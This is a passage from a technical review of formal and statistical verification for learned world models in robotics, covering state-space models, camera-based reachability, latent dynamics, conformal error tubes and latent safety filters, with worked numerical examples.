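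This is compatible with the stability results for Mamba's core, because the network in the study maps a whole input sequence to a whole output sequence without feeding its predictions back. The influence of earlier inputs on the cells can still fade as usual, while the nonlinear layers and input-dependent coefficients can respond steeply enough to separate nearby cases over a limited time span. The study is good evidence that Mamba can approximate chaotic motion over such a span, but it does not test whether a Mamba rollout would reproduce the system's long-run behavior.

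Hu and colleagues mention an earlier method, the Markov neural operator, that does predict chaotic systems one step at a time. Its training encourages dissipativity, meaning that states far from the normal range move back towards it. A chaotic loop can have this property. In the example with g clipped, any state outside the range from −1.7 to 1.7 moves at least halfway back to it at every step, but nearby runs inside the range can still separate.

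## World models that have been verified, and what they are made of

None of the world models built on S4 or Mamba has a safety proof, but researchers have recently proved properties of other world models. Of four systems published between December 2025 and September 2026, two learn only what a camera would see and take the laws of motion as given. The other two learn both.

### Known physics and a learned camera

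A controller that steers by camera images is hard to verify because no equation gives the image for each physical state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that computes a grayscale image from the state. This network is the entire world model, and it has no memory. The controller turns the image into an action, and known equations of motion give the next state.

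In their braking example, a car approaches a stopped one. If d is the distance and v the speed, each step of 0.1 seconds gives

d′ = d − 0.1v, v′ = max(0, v − 0.1(ku + a₀))

where u is the brake command, k the strength of the brake and a₀ the deceleration without braking. Suppose that d = 7, v = 6.2, k = 9 and a₀ = 0.4, and that the verifier has bounded u between 0.5 and 0.6 for this state. The next distance is then 6.38 and the next speed lies between 5.62 and 5.71. Repeating this for 20 steps gives a tube that contains every possible trajectory. If the distance stays above 0 throughout the tube, the car cannot crash.

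Geng and colleagues bounded u with auto_LiRPA, a tool that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. This keeps some of the correlations that interval propagation loses. They split the set of starting states into cells and tried to prove for each cell that the property always holds or always fails. The tasks have two or four state variables, and the time limit was 400 or 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. This left 1% of the starting set undecided for a car climbing a hill, 4% for a pendulum, 8% for a cart balancing a pole and 56% for the braking car. With interval propagation, they could decide nothing for the pendulum or the cart. The guarantees are deterministic but cover only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for the cart and 2 seconds for the braking car.

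Leaving out random inputs greatly narrowed the computed range of the safety margin. Earlier work replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which computes an image from the state and random numbers, so a verifier has to allow for every value of those numbers. On the cart task, the range was 0.963 wide with a GAN and 0.014 wide with the deterministic network.

Geng and colleagues also found that, for the larger starting boxes, between 83% and 96% of the remaining excess width came from bounding the camera network and the controller. The rest came from the equations of motion, so a recurrence that is easier to bound would have helped little here.

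A deterministic network produces one image per state, but a real scene also changes with the light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore adds the sun's altitude as a second input. Unlike a GAN's random numbers, this input has a physical range, from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows the altitude to change freely from one step to the next, so it covers more variation in lighting than could occur during a 12-second drive.

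Akinwande and colleagues chose every layer to make the network easier to verify. It has only 28,591 parameters and avoids layer normalisation, which verifiers can bound only loosely. It still contains one product of two variables, because the sun's altitude rescales the image. They enclose this product between linear bounds using a standard method called the McCormick relaxation. If both factors range from −1 to 1, these bounds allow any product from −1 to 1 even when both factors are 0, so they are useful only over small ranges.

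Their main test is again a braking car, with two state variables, but over 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells. For color images, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498. The other 1,825 were undecided after 550 GPU-hours, nearly all because the program had not reached them yet. (Most of the crashes are not the controller's fault. At full braking the car loses 7.93 metres per second every second, so it cannot stop in time from about a third of the starting states.)

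Computing forwards from the start was enough to verify only 461 of the safe cells. Verifying the other 4,216 also involved working backwards from the crash to find which states could still lead to one, then showing that the forward set contained none of those states at some intermediate step.

The type of network in the controller also affected how many cells the method verified in 10 GPU-hours. It verified 120 with a convolutional network for estimating distance, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and only 10 with the larger attention network from the original benchmark, although the larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

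### Learned dynamics

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) start with recorded pairs, each containing a state and the one that follows it. An encoder compresses each state to two numbers, and a second model learns how those numbers change.

Compression makes the dynamics ambiguous. Suppose the true system is x′ = 0.5x + 0.1y, with y between −1 and 1, and the encoder keeps only x. Then x = 1 can lead to any value from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the discarded y. Reed and colleagues therefore learn a set of possible next values for each latent point. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become more uncertain farther from the data.

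They then divide the latent plane into finitely many regions and build a graph with an arrow from each region to every region it might lead to. If every path from a region reaches the goal without passing through an obstacle, so does every real state that the encoder maps to that region. The proof is not limited to a fixed number of time steps, because a computer can search a finite graph completely.

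Their largest example is a simulated robot with 26 numbers, made up of the 24 distance readings it steers by and two position coordinates. Training and verification took just under two hours, and the verification proved that the robot reaches its goal from 48% of the latent space. Once the obstacles are fixed, the position determines all the readings, so the reduction from 26 numbers to 2 is less impressive than it sounds. But the method also helped on a system with six numbers. Without the encoder, verification used a coarser division into regions, took 51 minutes, and succeeded only for starting states already in the goal.

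In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) verify a robot's plans as it makes them. An encoder turns each camera image into 5 or 12 numbers. The latent state consists of these numbers and their change since the previous image, and a feedforward network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A second network classifies latent states by whether they violate a constraint. Before every action, the planner computes a tube of latent states around its plan and keeps the whole tube within the states that the second network classifies as safe.

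Conformal prediction sets the width of the tube by using past errors to bound the next one. Suppose there are 999 errors from held-out data, and the next error is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. Then the next error is no larger than the 990th smallest of these 999 with probability at least 99%. Over a ten-step plan, the probabilities of exceeding the bound at each step add up to at most 10%, so the latent state stays in the tube with probability at least 90%.

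In simulation, a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 centimetres. It stayed within the limit in 94% of trials when the planner used the tube, and in 25% to 31% without it. When two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle, all trials were safe with the tube, compared with 69% to 78% without it. On a third task, both versions were always safe. Each decision took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds, while the simulated robots run at 20 or 50 steps per second.

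The guarantee is weaker than these results. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the allowed failure probability to 0.4, so the guaranteed probability that a plan does not fail is at most 60%. The guarantee also covers only the 5 to 10 steps of one plan, while a task can take 100 steps. At 1% per step, the failure probabilities would add up to 100% over such a task. The theorem does not include the separate calibration needed for errors in the network that evaluates constraints.

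### Where linearity came in

| System | Learned parts | Numbers in the state | Horizon | Computing time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Camera | 2 to 4 | 20 steps | 400 to 800 s | Deterministic, for the model |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Camera | 2 | 238 steps | 550 GPU-hours, unfinished | Deterministic, for the model |
| Reed and colleagues | Encoder, dynamics | 3 to 26, reduced to 2 | Unlimited | Up to about 2 hours | 99.99% confidence, if the dynamics are smooth enough |
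| Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues | Encoder, dynamics, constraint check | 10 to 24 (latent) | 5 to 10 steps | 0.36 to 0.65 s per decision | 60% to 90% per plan, if errors are exchangeable |

None of these systems has a linear recurrent core. The first two have no learned recurrence. The method of Reed and colleagues doesn't require linear dynamics, because its graph only records which regions can follow which.

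The planner of Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues uses linear theory. It replaces the prediction network with its best linear approximation around each step of the plan. Deviations from the plan then follow a linear recurrence whose matrices change from step to step, and the tube is a sum of the effects of all earlier errors, much like the exact range of a linear classifier's score. Any smooth network can be linearized this way. The proof has a gap, however, because the theorem treats the linear approximation as exact. The network departs from that approximation as the state moves away from the plan, and the calibrated error does not include the difference.

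A model whose latent dynamics are linear throughout would close this gap. Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, come close to such a design. The Koopman approach adds coordinates until a nonlinear system becomes linear. For example, x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x² is nonlinear, but with the extra coordinate z = x² it becomes

x′ = 0.9x, y′ = 0.5y + z, z′ = 0.81z

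which is linear in x, y and z. For most systems no finite list of coordinates works exactly, so they train a neural network to find coordinates that work approximately. They compute reachable sets with linear controllers in these coordinates, translate the sets back with a neural network verifier and enlarge them by a conformal error bound. They applied this to a simulated swimmer with 28 state variables and a hopping robot with 11. This is the best evidence so far that linear latent dynamics make verification scale. However, the model has no nonlinear layers between one latent state and the next, unlike a stack of S4 or Mamba layers.

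There seems to be no published proof about a world model with S4, S5, LRU or Mamba dynamics. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (2026) comes closest, with a statistical test of a GRU, an LSTM and a selective SSM on a simulated pendulum on a cart. The test compares a bound τ on each model's prediction error with a measured separation Ω between outcomes. A model passes if ξ + 2τ < Ω, where ξ is a tolerance and τ is doubled because each of the two predictions being compared can be wrong by τ. Ω was 0.396, and τ was 0.141 for the GRU, 0.147 for the LSTM and 0.168 for the SSM. All three passed, the SSM by the smallest margin. The test treats the models as black boxes, so the SSM gained no advantage from its linear core.

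### Safety filters without a proof

A latent safety filter watches a robot's planned actions and overrides those that would lead to failure. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, describe how to build one in a Dreamer-type world model. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin for the latent state z, negative if z is a failure. The filter needs a value V(z), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, it satisfies

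V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where the maximum runs over all actions and z′ is the predicted next state. If the margin is 2 now, but even the best action leads to a state with value −1, then V(z) = −1 and the robot can no longer avoid failure.

Verification addresses the same question, but here a neural network learns V by trial and error in imagined rollouts, and nobody checks that the equation holds. A certificate would require proof that every state with V(z) ≥ 0 has a non-negative margin and an action leading to another such state. Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate the measure of what counts as failure, then apply the same threshold to V and assume that the errors in V are small.

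Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues compared their planner with a filter of this type. The filter was safe in every trial on the simulated arm, in 37% of trials with the rope and in none with the cube. They trained the filter themselves, so a better version might be safe more often, but the spread shows that a learned value guarantees little. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behavior, classes latent safety filters among the methods whose scores describe the model and only indirectly the task.

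A filter also fails if the latent state lacks the relevant information. For example, an ordinary camera image may not show how hot a pan is. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that such omissions can produce unsafe behavior.

### From the model to the real system

A proof about a model carries over to the real system only if the model's errors have a known limit. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most ε, and one step of the model's loop stretches a gap between two states by at most a factor L. After n steps, the predicted state is wrong by at most

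ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

| L | After 20 steps | After 238 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 20ε | 238ε |
| 1.1 | 57ε | 71 billion ε |

The core can affect L, provided the whole loop contracts, not just the core. But ε depends on the environment, so it cannot be calculated from the weights.

Suppose a model predicts x′ = 0.9x and x starts between −1 and 1. Because the eigenvalue, 0.9, is below 1, the predicted x never leaves this range. If the environment actually follows x′ = 1.05x, the real x grows without limit. Testing the model on the starting range would give a one-step error of at most ε = 0.15, which implies a total error of at most 1.5. Even within that bound, the real x could reach 2.5, where a single prediction is wrong by 0.375 and the measured ε no longer holds.

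To avoid this circle, a verifier needs a range from −r to r that contains the predictions plus all errors possible within that range. Here the total error can be 1.5r, which is more than r, so no r works. If the environment followed x′ = 0.95x, the total error would be at most 0.5r, and r = 2 would work because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Reed and colleagues answer this problem best. Their error bound at each point is B·σ, where σ is the Gaussian process's uncertainty there and B limits how irregular the true dynamics can be. They include this error when they draw the arrows, so the proof applies to the system itself. The proof assumes noise-free data and a correct B, and finding B requires a limit on how steeply the unknown dynamics can change.

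Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues do not need this limit, but their method requires new errors to be exchangeable with those on the calibration data. The calibration data come from expert demonstrations, while the planner picks actions by searching the model, and this search may favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. To reduce the risk, they keep the tube inside the region where most of the calibration data lie. This rules out unfamiliar states but does not make the errors exchangeable.

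The two camera models have no formal error bound. In 20 test runs per task, Geng and colleagues found that trajectories with the learned camera differed from those with the original camera by less than 1% of the state's range on three tasks and by 4.5% on the braking task. Akinwande and colleagues compared individual images. In both projects the original camera was part of a simulator, so these comparisons don't measure how much the learned cameras differ from real cameras on a road. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound as the next step. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to learn a model from sampled trajectories, compute its reachable set and then apply conformal inference to account for the model's errors.

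Even a model with ε = 0 can be unsafe to rely on. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system whose latent model is exact and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. A simple case has two variables, x′ = 0.5x and y′ = 1.1y, and an encoder that keeps only x. The latent model x′ = 0.5x is exact. But if y starts at 0.1 and the safety limit is y = 1, the system crosses the limit after 25 steps, and no check computed from x can detect this.

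If the hidden variable instead follows y′ = 0.9y plus a disturbance of at most 0.01, it settles within 0.1 of zero, and a fixed safety margin can cover it. Mootz and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems. Under some technical conditions, a latent certificate carries over with a finite margin exactly when the safety-relevant part of the state is detectable, meaning that any component of it the encoder cannot capture decays on its own. This condition depends on the eigenvalues of the environment's hidden part, which do not appear in the model's weights.
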